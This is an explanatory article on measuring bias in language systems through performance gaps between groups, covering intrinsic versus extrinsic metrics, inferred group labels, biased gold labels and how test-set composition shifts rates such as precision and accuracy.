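# Measuring bias in language systems by performance gaps between groups, and how unbalanced test sets distort the result

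## What it means to measure bias on a task

People use language systems to sort job applications, translate documents, filter comments and answer questions. A system can work well on average but still work worse for women than for men, or for speakers of one dialect than another. To measure such gaps, researchers usually run the system on test examples, split the examples by the group they concern, and compare its performance across groups. A *group* here means people who share a sensitive attribute such as gender or race, or the texts by or about them.

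One system of this kind takes a short online biography and outputs the person's occupation, a step that recruiting software might automate. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained several such classifiers in *Bias in Bios*. They illustrate the task with a made-up biography whose first sentence introduces Nancy Lee as a registered nurse. They remove that sentence, and the rest, about her degree and her years in weight loss surgery and patient support, is the *input*. The occupation in the missing sentence is the *gold label*, the answer that the test set counts as correct. The classifier's answer, one of 28 occupations, is its *prediction*. Because the text calls Nancy "she", the biography goes into the group of women, a label that only the person measuring bias needs.

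### Inside the model, or on the task

One way to look for bias is to use an *intrinsic* measure, which examines the model's internal representations without giving it a task. Language models represent words as vectors (long lists of numbers), and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, such as "programmer, engineer, scientist" and "nurse, teacher, librarian", and two sets of attribute words, such as "man, male" and "woman, female". It uses the geometry of the vectors to compute how differently the two target sets relate to the male and female words.

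An *extrinsic* bias measure compares a system's outputs on a task between groups. For the biographies, it could be the share of female nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses, minus the same share for male nurses. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) makes the same distinction between the geometry of text representations and unequal performance on tasks.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, argue for extrinsic measures with the example of a CV filter. If the filter picks qualified men more often than qualified women, the harm is clear because qualified women lose interviews. An intrinsic measure might show that male names lie closer to "career" in vector space, but nobody can tell from that what will happen to an applicant. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) also found no reliable correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic results. Even so, about a third of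 the 36 papers on gender bias that Orgad and Belinkov reviewed reported no extrinsic measure.

Extrinsic measures can be split further by whether they need gold labels. *Performance* measures need them, because counting the nurses that a classifier missed requires knowing who is a nurse. *Prediction* measures only compare outputs. For example, one can change "she" to "he" throughout a biography that the classifier labeled "nurse" and check whether the label becomes "physician". The two versions form a *counterfactual pair*, two examples that differ only in the words that signal the group, and the measure can be as simple as the percentage of pairs for which the label changes.

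Prediction measures are easy to compute, but a change from a right answer to a wrong one counts the same as a change from wrong to right. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, the swap shows what the classifier would have predicted had the biography used the other gender's words, not what it would have predicted had Nancy been a man, since a man with her career might have written a different biography.

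### Five rates from one small table

Suppose someone tests an occupation classifier on 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men, and cares only about the label "nurse". All other occupations count as "not a nurse", so mistaking a dentist for a surgeon is no error here. With invented round numbers, the results are:

| Gold label and prediction | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, predicted "nurse" (correct) | 360 | 60 |
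| Nurse, predicted something else (wrong) | 40 | 40 |
| Not a nurse, predicted "nurse" (wrong) | 90 | 90 |
| Not a nurse, predicted something else (correct) | 510 | 810 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Five common measures come out of these eight counts. The *gap* is the women's value minus the men's, in percentage points.

| Measure | What it is the share of | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
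| Accuracy | all examples, with a correct prediction | 870/1,000 = 87% | 870/1,000 = 87% | 0 |
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | nurses, predicted "nurse" | 360/400 = 90% | 60/100 = 60% | +30 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | people who are not nurses, predicted "nurse" | 90/600 = 15% | 90/900 = 10% | +5 |
| Precision | "nurse" predictions, where the person is a nurse | 360/450 = 80% | 60/150 = 40% | +40 |
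| Selection rate | all examples, predicted "nurse" | 450/1,000 = 45% | 150/1,000 = 15% | +30 |

In both columns, the classifier misses 40 nurses and wrongly labels 90 other people as nurses, so accuracy alone shows no gap. But it misses 40 of the 400 female nurses (10%) and 40 of the 100 male nurses (40%), which makes a male nurse four times as likely to go unrecognised.

Whether the sign of a gap is good or bad for a group depends on the metric. A higher TPR helps women who are nurses. A higher FPR means that the classifier more often mistakes women in other occupations for nurses, which harms a female surgeon looking for surgical work.

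The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome. Here, "nurse" would be favourable if the classifier were drawing up a shortlist for a nursing job. Because the selection rate ignores the gold label, it is a prediction measure in Orgad and Belinkov's sense, while the other four are performance measures.

The invented classifier fails three fairness criteria based on these comparisons. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) gives the usual definitions: *demographic parity* requires equal selection rates, *equal opportunity* requires equal TPRs, and *equalized odds* requires both equal TPRs and equal FPRs.

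### Composition, and two meanings of "balanced"

Besides the errors, the table gives four numbers that do not depend on the classifier: 400 women who are nurses, 600 women who are not, 100 men who are nurses and 900 men who are not. Each combination of group and label is a *cell*, and the number of examples in every cell is the test set's *composition*. The composition determines each group's *base rate*, the share of its examples that truly have the label: 40% for the women and 10% for the men. Han and colleagues put these figures first on their checklist for reporting fairness results, ahead of the choice of measure.

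This test set is balanced *by group* because it has 1,000 examples of each gender. It isn't balanced *within labels*, which would require equal numbers of women and men under every label, because women outnumber men four to one under "nurse". Balance within labels implies balance by group, but the reverse doesn't hold, so the word "balanced" alone is ambiguous. Orgad and Belinkov specify in a footnote that they mean balance within labels. The distinction matters for their data because women make up over 90% of the nurses in the biographies collection.

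One could balance the invented set within labels by discarding examples at random until 100 nurses and 600 non-nurses of each gender remain. If the classifier's TPR and FPR for each gender stay the same, it now labels 180 women as nurses, 90 of them correctly, and 120 men, 60 of them correctly. Precision is then 50% for both genders, so the 40-point gap in precision disappears even though the classifier hasn't changed.

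To test a large language model, *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) drew 135 biographies of women and 135 of men for each occupation, then put different first names into the same 270 texts. The model's true positive rate (TPR) was higher when the name's perceived gender matched the stereotype of the occupation. Because the biographies had gold labels, their counterfactual versions could be used to measure performance.

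### Where group labels come from

This measurement requires knowing which biographies are about women. Most language datasets don't record this, and adding it by hand is slow and expensive, as Ethayarajh notes. So researchers infer the group from clues in the text or its metadata, and each kind of clue introduces its own errors.

Pronouns are a fairly good source of gender labels for English biographies in the third person, because the subject or someone who knows the subject usually wrote the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues call these labels "(likely) self-identified" gender, and they concede that they can't be sure who wrote any given text. Pronouns don't indicate race, or the gender of people who write about themselves as "I".

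*Names* are available far more often and are much less reliable. A typical tool looks up how often a name belongs to women in some reference population. If 77% of the Leslies there are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and gets the other 23% wrong. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) give this example in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, where they compared such tools with the self-reports of 19,924 authors of social science articles. The most popular tool was wrong for 4.6% of them overall, but it was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men, and it was wrong for 43% of Chinese women.

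*Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) found similarly uneven errors in three name tools, including that most popular one, when checked against the self-reported gender of 11,999 marathon finishers. Overall error rates were between about 5% and 9%, but the best tool erred on 0.4% of runners with European nationalities and 12.8% of those with Asian ones. This is probably partly because Chinese names spelled in Roman letters lose the characters that can distinguish a man's name from a woman's.

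A modest rate of gender mislabeling can distort the measured gap when one group is small. In the invented table, 400 women and 100 men are nurses. If a tool that infers gender from names mislabels one in ten of each, the group labeled as male nurses contains 40 women and only 90 men. If the classifier correctly identifies these women as nurses as often as it does other women, the measured TPR for "men" rises from 60% to 69%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20.

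Leaving out doubtful names reduces labelling errors but can bias the test set. When Sebo and colleagues kept only the best tool's predictions made with at least 90% confidence, the error rate among labelled names fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about a fifth of the runners no longer had a label. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) points out that assigning the likelier gender to an ambiguous name produces systematic error, while excluding the name produces selection bias. The excluded names are probably not a random sample, because the errors cluster by nationality.

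*Self-report* avoids guessing. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* ranks it as the most valid source for a person's identity, but says it is not feasible for large publication databases. Gautam and colleagues argue that without self-reports, nobody can know how inaccurate a name-based tool is in a new setting. Error rates from authors who mostly live in the United States are a poor guide to error rates for users in India.

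*Annotators*, people paid to read and label examples, can supply missing group labels, but they record how someone comes across to a reader, which may differ from how the person identifies. Perception is sometimes the right thing to record, such as when testing whether a system reacts to how a name sounds, but it is a poor substitute for identity when the question is who gets worse service. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that crowdsourced labels can carry the annotators' biases.

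For race, many studies of social media text use a *dialect classifier*. The best-known one comes from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). The researchers took 59.2 million tweets with location data, looked up the racial make-up of the census area each tweet came from (typically 600 to 3,000 residents), and averaged it over each user's tweets. They then fitted a model that links words to demographic categories. For any message, the model gives the probability that its language is the kind associated with African-American neighbourhoods.

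Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy" and stress that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and not all of its speakers are African-American. Later work has often used the model's output as the group label anyway. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for example, used the model to estimate the dialect of tweets and study whether toxicity filters treat African-American English unfairly. A gap measured this way is between kinds of text, and inferring a gap between Black and white authors requires further argument. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls the recognition of dialect from writing "tricky and contended" and prefers labels from human annotators. *Data Caricatures* (2025) used the 2016 classifier to select texts, which were then judged by three annotators who identify as speakers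 of the dialect.

Gender labels almost always take one of two values, whatever their source. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems. Of the 151 that studied gender, 138 treated it as binary, often because the available datasets record nothing else. Tools that infer gender from names also return only binary categories, so they mislabel every non-binary person (*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, 2025). Most existing datasets therefore can't be used to measure a gap for people outside the two categories, and the absence of a reported gap is not evidence that a system serves them equally well.

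A performance gap between groups depends on both the system and the test set, though people read it as a fact about the system alone. Changing either the system or the test set can change the gap.

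## Deciding what a performance gap would be evidence of

People who measure gaps usually want to know whether a system harms one group more than another. A gap supports that conclusion only together with several premises, which papers often leave unstated. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The system's outputs have consequences for people.
2. The chosen measure counts errors that bring about one of these consequences.
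3. The gold labels are correct, so what the measure counts as errors really are errors.
4. The groups in the test set are comparable.
5. Therefore, if the measure comes out worse for one group, that group bears more of the harm.

Suppose 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men apply through the CV filter from the previous section, and its TPR is 70% for the women and 80% for the men. It then rejects 300 qualified women and 200 qualified men. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that one might be more forgiving of an FPR gap here, since only the TPR gap means that the filter leaves out valid candidates.

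A hate-speech filter can do harm by removing a harmless post (a false positive), which silences the author, or by letting an abusive post through (a false negative), which leaves the target exposed. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2021) uses such cases to argue that the best measure depends on the task.

The two errors also require different groupings. Researchers have to group posts by author to find out whose harmless posts the filter removes, and by target to find out whom it leaves exposed to hate speech. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues grouped 10,000 English test tweets by the gender of the target. Their filters caught hate speech against men 6 percentage points less often than hate speech against women. The same test set can't be used to tell whether the filters remove more harmless posts by women than by men.

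### Why an intrinsic score is a poor substitute

An intrinsic measure would be far more convenient because it needs no gold labels or task, and a single score could cover every product built on the same model. But the score can substitute for measuring performance gaps only if it predicts them.

The score that researchers have checked most often is WEAT, the word-vector test from the previous section. For a word *w*, one first computes how much closer it lies to male words than to female words, using the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

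s(w) = average cosine of w with the male words − average cosine of w with the female words

WEAT then compares two sets of target words, such as career words and family words:

WEAT = (average s over career words − average s over family words) / standard deviation of s over all of them

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether WEAT scores change together with performance gaps on a task. They trained word vectors, computed WEAT, built a system on the vectors and measured the system's gaps in precision and recall. Then they altered the vectors and repeated the procedure. To reduce bias, they either removed some stereotypical sentences from the training text or pushed pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart in the finished vectors. To increase bias, they did the reverse. They made vectors with both word2vec and fastText, in English and Spanish. The tasks were hate-speech detection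 in both languages and, in English only, coreference resolution, which means working out which words in a text refer to the same person.

WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with the performance gaps across conditions. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec embeddings but not significant with fastText. For English hate speech detection, WEAT and the gaps had no overall relationship. The recall gap rose with WEAT when the researchers had altered the finished vectors, but fell as WEAT rose when they had altered the training text. In Spanish, the gender scores never correlated positively with the gaps. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that nobody should use WEAT to judge whether a debiasing method works.

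These were simple word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, studied masked language models, which learn by filling in blanked-out words and represent each word in its context. They took seven such models and applied three debiasing methods to each, which gave 28 models with the originals. Their intrinsic scores count how often a model gives a stereotypical sentence a higher probability than its anti-stereotypical twin. (Strictly, these scores use the model's output probabilities and not its internal vectors, but researchers call them intrinsic because they involve no downstream task.)

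Kaneko and colleagues compared three intrinsic scores with three task measures, including the TPR gap on the biographies. Two of the nine rank correlations were statistically significant before the models were trained on the tasks, and only one was afterward. None of the significant correlations involved the biographies. The debiasing methods lowered all three intrinsic scores, but the measured bias on the biographies tended to increase.

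Their explanation is that models relearn bias from the task's own training data. Some of this bias is in the texts, as in the biographies data, which contain about 35,000 masculine words and 21,000 feminine ones. The labels can also be biased, for example when a model learns from them that "a nurse is walking" implies "a woman is walking". A score taken before this training can't reflect what the model learns from it.

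The correlations may instead have been weak because the two measures captured different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that one of the WEAT word lists concerns mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test, WinoBias, concerns occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of word vectors per condition and took the WEAT words from the task data. For coreference, these were the stereotypically male and female occupations in WinoBias, together with "he", "him", "she" and "her".

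Using the matched words, the correlation between WEAT and the coreference gaps was 0.83 to 0.91. Using the standard word lists, it was −0.22 to 0.11. A second intrinsic score, computed by training a small classifier on the word vectors, had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.67 with the gaps when the matched words were used.

The coreference result is strong, but the set-up favoured it. Katô and Miyao also used the matched words and their near neighbours to make the vectors more or less biased, so they varied exactly the associations that the task depends on. For hate speech, matching the words helped little. WEAT's correlations with the gender gaps ran from −0.14 to 0.33, and those with the gaps between white-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets from −0.23 to 0.24. Katô and Miyao suspect this is because a hateful word doesn't make a tweet hateful, whereas coreference depends mainly on linking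 a pronoun to an occupation. They also warn against replacing the coreference test with WEAT. Even at a WEAT score of 0, a gap of about 0.1 remained in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

The texts used for the intrinsic measure matter too. Orgad and Belinkov measured how easily one can extract gender from the internal representations of occupation classifiers, and compared this with one of the classifiers' fairness measures. When they took the intrinsic measure on the biographies, the squared correlation (r²) was 0.567, so a straight-line relationship accounted for about 57% of the variation. When they took it on WinoBias sentences instead, keeping the same classifiers and the same results on the biographies, r² fell to 0.025.

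### Newer models, and a more favourable picture

Most people now adapt a language model by writing a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. This avoids the relearning that Kaneko and colleagues describe, so intrinsic scores might work better here. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four open models, including two versions of Llama 3, on WinoBias sentences. For each of 40 occupations, they subtracted the rate at which the model picked that occupation when the pronoun was female from the rate when it was male. They calculated an intrinsic version of this difference from the probabilities the model gave to each occupation as a continuation, and a prompted version from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of differences correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. For question answering about other attributes, the lowest correlations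 ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

These correlations are less surprising than they look, because both scores apply the same measure to the same sentences and neither examines internal representations. Each correlation is also across occupations within one model, so it shows that a model that links carpenters to men without a prompt also does so with one, but not that a model with a lower intrinsic score will have a smaller gap. In the larger Llama model, a simple prompt cut the average size of the bias from 22% to 10%, while the correlation was still 0.94. Someone who had only the intrinsic score would have overestimated the bias with the prompt by about a factor of two.

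Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested this more directly by reducing the intrinsic bias and checking whether the gaps shrank. They trained three open models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. In Llama 3.1, one of the three, the difference between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then trained each model to predict income, employment or credit risk from a person's data written out as text, and compared the gaps with and without the earlier training.

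The gaps shrank in 23 of 27 comparisons. Most changes were small, such as a fall from 0.308 to 0.303 in Llama's selection-rate gap for income. Across all comparisons, the reductions were statistically significant for selection rates and equalized odds, but not for accuracy (p = 0.089). In one exception, Llama's selection-rate gap for credit risk more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118. Arzaghi and colleagues state that their experiments establish no direct or monotonic relationship between intrinsic scores and fairness on a task.

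So reducing intrinsic bias probably helps somewhat, at least for gender and for decisions of this kind. But an intrinsic score seems to predict performance gaps best when it is computed from the task's own words or texts, and someone who has those texts, with gold labels and group labels, can measure the gap directly.

### When the gold labels are biased

Inferring harm from a performance gap assumes that the gold labels are right, and for offensive language they often aren't. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that features of African-American English were correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets learned the pattern, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English as offensive as other tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call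 a tweet in African-American English offensive when they were told its dialect, which suggests that at least part of the problem lay in how people had read the tweets.

To see how this affects a performance gap, suppose we have 1,000 tweets in African-American English and 1,000 in another dialect, with 100 offensive tweets in each set. The annotators label all the offensive tweets correctly, but they also label 180 of the 900 harmless tweets in African-American English as offensive.

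A filter that copies the annotators exactly has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% against the gold labels for both dialects. It shows no gap, even though it silences 20% of the harmless tweets in African-American English and none of those in the other dialect. A second filter makes no real mistakes and flags only the 100 offensive tweets in each set. This filter does show a gap. Its measured TPR is 100% for the other dialect but only 36% (100 of 280) for African-American English, because the annotators wrongly labelled 180 harmless tweets as offensive.

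A prediction measure avoids this problem because it does not use the gold labels of the test tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on existing datasets and compared how often each one flagged tweets in the two dialects. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of this research, reports higher rates for African-American English in all five datasets. Differences in the tweets' content might explain this, so Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets that contain the same keyword. The disparity mostly persisted. Among tweets containing a common insult for women, one classifier was 2.7 times as likely to label those in African-American English as hate speech, although it was slightly less likely to do so among tweets containing a racial slur.

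Gold labels also depend on who does the labelling. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African-American English. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators rated anti-Black tweets as more offensive and racist than tweets that were merely vulgar or in African-American English, by 2.4 to 3.6 standard deviations. White annotators and liberal annotators also rated tweets in African-American English as slightly more racist than vulgar tweets, by about 0.2 standard deviations, while Black annotators and conservative annotators showed no significant difference. The choice of annotators therefore has fairly little effect on labels for blatant cases, but it can change the labels for borderline cases, which decide many false positives.

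Checking labels for dialect bias is difficult. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) reports no known dataset with human annotations for both toxicity and African-American English, so it infers the dialect with the model of Blogett and colleagues. Telling annotators the dialect might reduce the bias, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* cautions that it can also feed their prejudices. The same survey describes an automatic repair in which the language model GPT-3 rewrites a tweet from African-American English into a white-aligned dialect. If the rewritten version is labelled "non-toxic", the original gets that label too. This only works if the rewriting preserves the meaning.

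The same problem arises in hiring when the gold label for a CV is whether a past recruiter hired the person. A filter that reproduces the recruiter's prejudice will then score perfectly for every group.

### When the groups differ

The remaining premise is that the groups are comparable. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show why this matters, even with correct labels and plentiful data, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (a disaggregated evaluation reports performance separately for each group). The best possible value of a performance measure depends on how hard a group's cases are. If one group's cases are harder than another's, even the best possible model will usually have a performance gap.

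Suppose every CV is either strong or mixed, and 90% of people with strong CVs are qualified, compared with 40% of people with mixed ones. These rates are the same for women and men, but mixed CVs are more common among the women, perhaps because more of them took career breaks. The filter uses only the CV. It picks every strong one and rejects every mixed one, which is the most accurate rule possible with that information.

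| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Strong CVs | 500 | 800 |
| Mixed CVs | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 650 | 800 |
| Qualified applicants picked | 450 | 720 |
| TPR | 69% | 90% |

The TPR gap is 21 points, yet the filter treats people with the same kind of CV identically. Rejecting 185 randomly chosen men with strong CVs would close the gap by lowering the men's TPR to 69%, the same as the women's. No woman would be better off, and the filter would be rejecting men for being men. A TPR gap therefore doesn't prove that the model handles one group's CVs badly, and equal TPRs don't guarantee fairness.

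Pfohl and colleagues propose adding a *controlled* comparison to the plain one. For each group, they reweight the whole population to match the group's mix of some control variable, then subtract the performance on this reweighted population from the group's actual performance. In the example, the filter is right about 90% of strong CVs and 60% of mixed ones. Reweighting the whole population to the women's half-and-half mix gives an accuracy of 75%, which is also the women's actual accuracy. The difference is zero, so the mix of CVs accounts for the whole accuracy gap between women (75%) and men (84%).

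Which variable to control for depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish several patterns. The table below applies the four simplest to CVs, and its last column assumes a model that doesn't take gender as an input.

| Pattern | How the groups differ | What explains the gap when held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group has more CVs of a certain kind, but a given CV means the same for both | The CV |
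| Label shift | More people in one group are qualified, but qualified people's CVs look alike | The gold label |
| Outcome shift | Both groups have the same mix of CVs, but a given CV means something different | Neither |
| Presentation shift | Equally many are qualified, but the groups write their CVs differently | Neither |

Presentation shift is a real possibility for language systems. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised this possibility when they noted that a man with Nancy Lee's career might have written a different biography. If men and women describe the same work in different words, neither the text nor the gold label alone will explain the gap.

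Controlling for the text of a CV is also difficult, because it requires similar CVs from both groups, and pronouns, names and style often reveal the group. If every woman's text contains "she" and no man's does, then reweighting the population to match the women's texts selects only the women, and the difference is zero for any model, however bad. To learn anything, an evaluator would have to control for something coarser than the full text, such as years of experience, and defend that choice.

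The method can also hide real faults, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the filter's training data included few mixed CVs, and its decisions on them were almost random. This would hurt women more, since they have more of these CVs, but the controlled comparison would again show a gap of zero. The comparison can't distinguish inherently hard cases from those the developers neglected.

Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on American census survey data. Controlling for the input data explained the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups better when predicting income than when predicting public health insurance. In the insurance task, knowing a person's group improved predictions for nearly all groups, which suggests that the relationship between the input data and insurance coverage differed between groups. Without knowing how the data arose, they could test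 such hypotheses but not settle the cause.

A performance gap is even harder to interpret if the test set leaves some people out. For example, a set of CVs from people recruiters had already shortlisted may lack the women those recruiters overlooked. Pfohl and colleagues show that both plain and controlled comparisons may then be invalid, unless one makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

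### A reason to investigate

Defenders of gap measurements can accept all of this and still think the gaps are worth measuring. In the CV example, the filter rejects 200 of 650 qualified women and 80 of 800 qualified men. If the gold labels are right and the applicants are typical, qualified women really do lose interviews more often than qualified men, whatever the cause. The employer could reduce the gap by asking people with mixed CVs for a work sample. But the employer can't tell from the gap alone whether the filter reacts to gender, whether its developers had too few examples of some kinds of CV, or whether CVs are less informative about women than about men.

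Each cause needs a different remedy. Retraining on additional mixed CVs helps if the model was poorly trained on them, but not if the CVs lack the necessary information. If the filter reacts to words like "she", counterfactual pairs can reveal it, and removing those words may help. If the labels are wrong, better training on the same labels will make the filter copy the annotators' mistakes more closely. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend first examining how bias enters the datasets during collection and labelling.

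Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlled comparisons alongside uncontrolled ones, with control variables chosen from knowledge of the field. Deciding which differences between groups a fair system may pass on is still a value judgement. Someone who thinks career breaks shouldn't count against applicants will object to the 21-point gap even though the mix of CVs explains all of it. A gap of zero needs the same scrutiny, since the filter that copied its annotators' mistakes had no gap.

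## Choosing a measure: which gaps depend on the make-up of the test set

In the invented nurse example, removing 300 female nurses and 300 men in other occupations from the test set eliminated a 40-point gap in precision but left the TPR gap at 30 points, with no change to the classifier. This is because each gender's TPR is calculated only from its nurses, whereas its precision also depends on its members in other occupations.

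### Rates that stay inside one cell

Only female nurses count towards the women's TPR for "nurse". An evaluator who keeps a random 100 of the 400 female nurses will still find a TPR of about 90%. The estimate is less precise with fewer biographies, but its expected value (the average over many such random draws) stays the same. The FPR works the same way, using the women who are not nurses. A gap in either rate is the difference between two such numbers, so changing the number of examples per cell doesn't shift the gap on average.

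This holds only if the evaluator adds or removes examples at random within each cell. With 28 occupations, "not a nurse" covers the other 27. Suppose the classifier mistakes 30% of female physicians for nurses but only 2% of women in the other 26 jobs. The FPR for women is then 16% if half of the women who aren't nurses are physicians, but under 5% if a tenth are. When there are more than two labels, the FPR for one label therefore depends on the proportions of the other labels.

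The mix of easy and hard cases inside a cell matters too, as it did with the strong and mixed CVs. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes the same point about the FPRs of tools that rate how risky it is to release a defendant, and adds that worse predictions can even lower a group's FPR. Suppose a tool has no information to tell the members of a group apart, so it gives them all the group's average risk. If that average is below the threshold for detention, the tool flags nobody in the group and its FPR for the group is zero.

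Under label shift, one of the patterns Pfohl and colleagues distinguish, texts with the same label have the same distribution in both groups. Any model that doesn't use gender then has the same TPR and FPR for both groups, regardless of its accuracy. These rates may differ between groups if the model uses gender, even if it is the most accurate model possible.

A model can't easily ignore gender in biographies, because they contain "she" or "he". Suppose a phrase such as "works on a hospital ward" appears in 30% of nurses' biographies and 5% of other people's, regardless of gender. With the base rates of the invented set (40% and 10%), a woman whose biography contains the phrase has an 80% chance of being a nurse, and a man has a 40% chance. A model that has learned these odds and uses no other evidence will classify her as a nurse but not him. The phrase therefore produces a TPR gap of 30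 points. Rebalancing the test set won't remove this gap, because it comes from the composition of the *training* data. The rule about cell counts applies only to a system that has already been trained, and retraining produces a different one.

### Accuracy and Simpson's paradox

Accuracy combines all of a group's cells:

accuracy for a group = sum over labels of (the label's share of the group × the group's TPR on that label)

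With two labels, the TPR on the second label is 1 − FPR. The shares in this formula come from the test set, so they alone can create a gap. In the following invented example, the classifier is more accurate on label A than on label B, and most of the women have label A.

| | Share with A | Share with B | TPR on A | TPR on B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
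| Women | 80% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Women, with a worse classifier | 80% | 20% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

In the first two rows, the classifier has the same TPR for women and men on each label. Its accuracy is still 12 points higher for women, only because more of them have the easy label. In the last row, its TPR is 0.05 lower for women than for men on each label, but its accuracy is still higher for women, 0.81 to 0.74.

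This is an instance of *Simpson's paradox*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association in a population that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides the population into subpopulations. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) recounts the best-known case. In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of men who applied and 35% of women, but the rates within individual departments showed no such pattern. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. In the accuracy example, the labels correspond to the departments.

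Something close to this reversal also appeared in a classifier that predicts whether a client earns more than $50,000. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) tested FairDream, a tool that retrains such classifiers to make them fairer. The retrained model seemed to strongly favour clients aged 29 to 37 over those aged 16 to 29. Among clients with the same true income label, though, the two age groups had roughly equal chances of a high-income prediction. The paper calls this a near-Simpson reversal because it reserves the full name for cases where the order strictly flips within every label.

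An evaluator who has both the shares and the TPRs can split an accuracy gap into two parts:

accuracy gap = sum over labels of (average share × gap in TPR) + sum over labels of (gap in share × average TPR)

The averages here weight the two groups equally. For the worse classifier, the first part, which comes from its different performance on the two groups, is 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The second part, which comes from the mix of labels, is 0.6 × 0.875 − 0.6 × 0.675 = +0.12. Together they give the women's 7-point lead.

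Balancing the test set within labels removes the second part, because every label then has equal numbers of women and men. The first part still depends on how common each label is. If a classifier scores 10 points higher for women on label A and 10 points lower on label B, its overall score is 6 points higher for women on a balanced set with 80% label A, and 6 points lower on one with 20% label A.

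The 7-point lead is still accurate. If the test set resembles the system's users, the system will be right more often for women than for men. The lead is misleading only if readers take it as evidence that the system handles a woman's case at least as well as a man's case of the same kind.

### Precision and the base rate

To see how precision depends on composition, take a group in which a share *b* (the base rate) are nurses. The classifier correctly labels TPR × b of the group as nurses, and wrongly labels FPR × (1 − b) of it as nurses. Precision is the correct part of that total:

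precision = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.02 for both women and men, and 10% of the women and 1% of the men are nurses. Among 10,000 women, it finds 800 of the 1,000 nurses and wrongly labels 180 of the other 9,000 as nurses. Among 10,000 men, it finds 80 of the 100 nurses and wrongly labels 198 of the other 9,900.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
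| Correct "nurse" labels | 800 | 80 |
| Wrong "nurse" labels | 180 | 198 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Selection rate | 9.8% | 2.8% |

The classifier has the same error rates for both groups, but most of the men it labels as nurses have other jobs. A recruiter reading the shortlist would learn to distrust it for men. The selection rate, which is the share of each group labelled as nurses, correctly or not, also differs by a factor of more than three. F1, a common score in work on gender in machine translation, changes with the base rate too because it includes precision.

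Dividing the correct labels by the wrong ones gives a simpler version of the formula:

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × b / (1 − b)

This explains why the precision gap disappeared in the nurse example. The classifier's TPR was six times its FPR for both women (90% and 15%) and men (60% and 10%). Once balancing had made the base rates equal, the right-hand side was the same for both groups, so their precision was equal despite the 30-point gap in TPR.

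### Independence, separation and sufficiency

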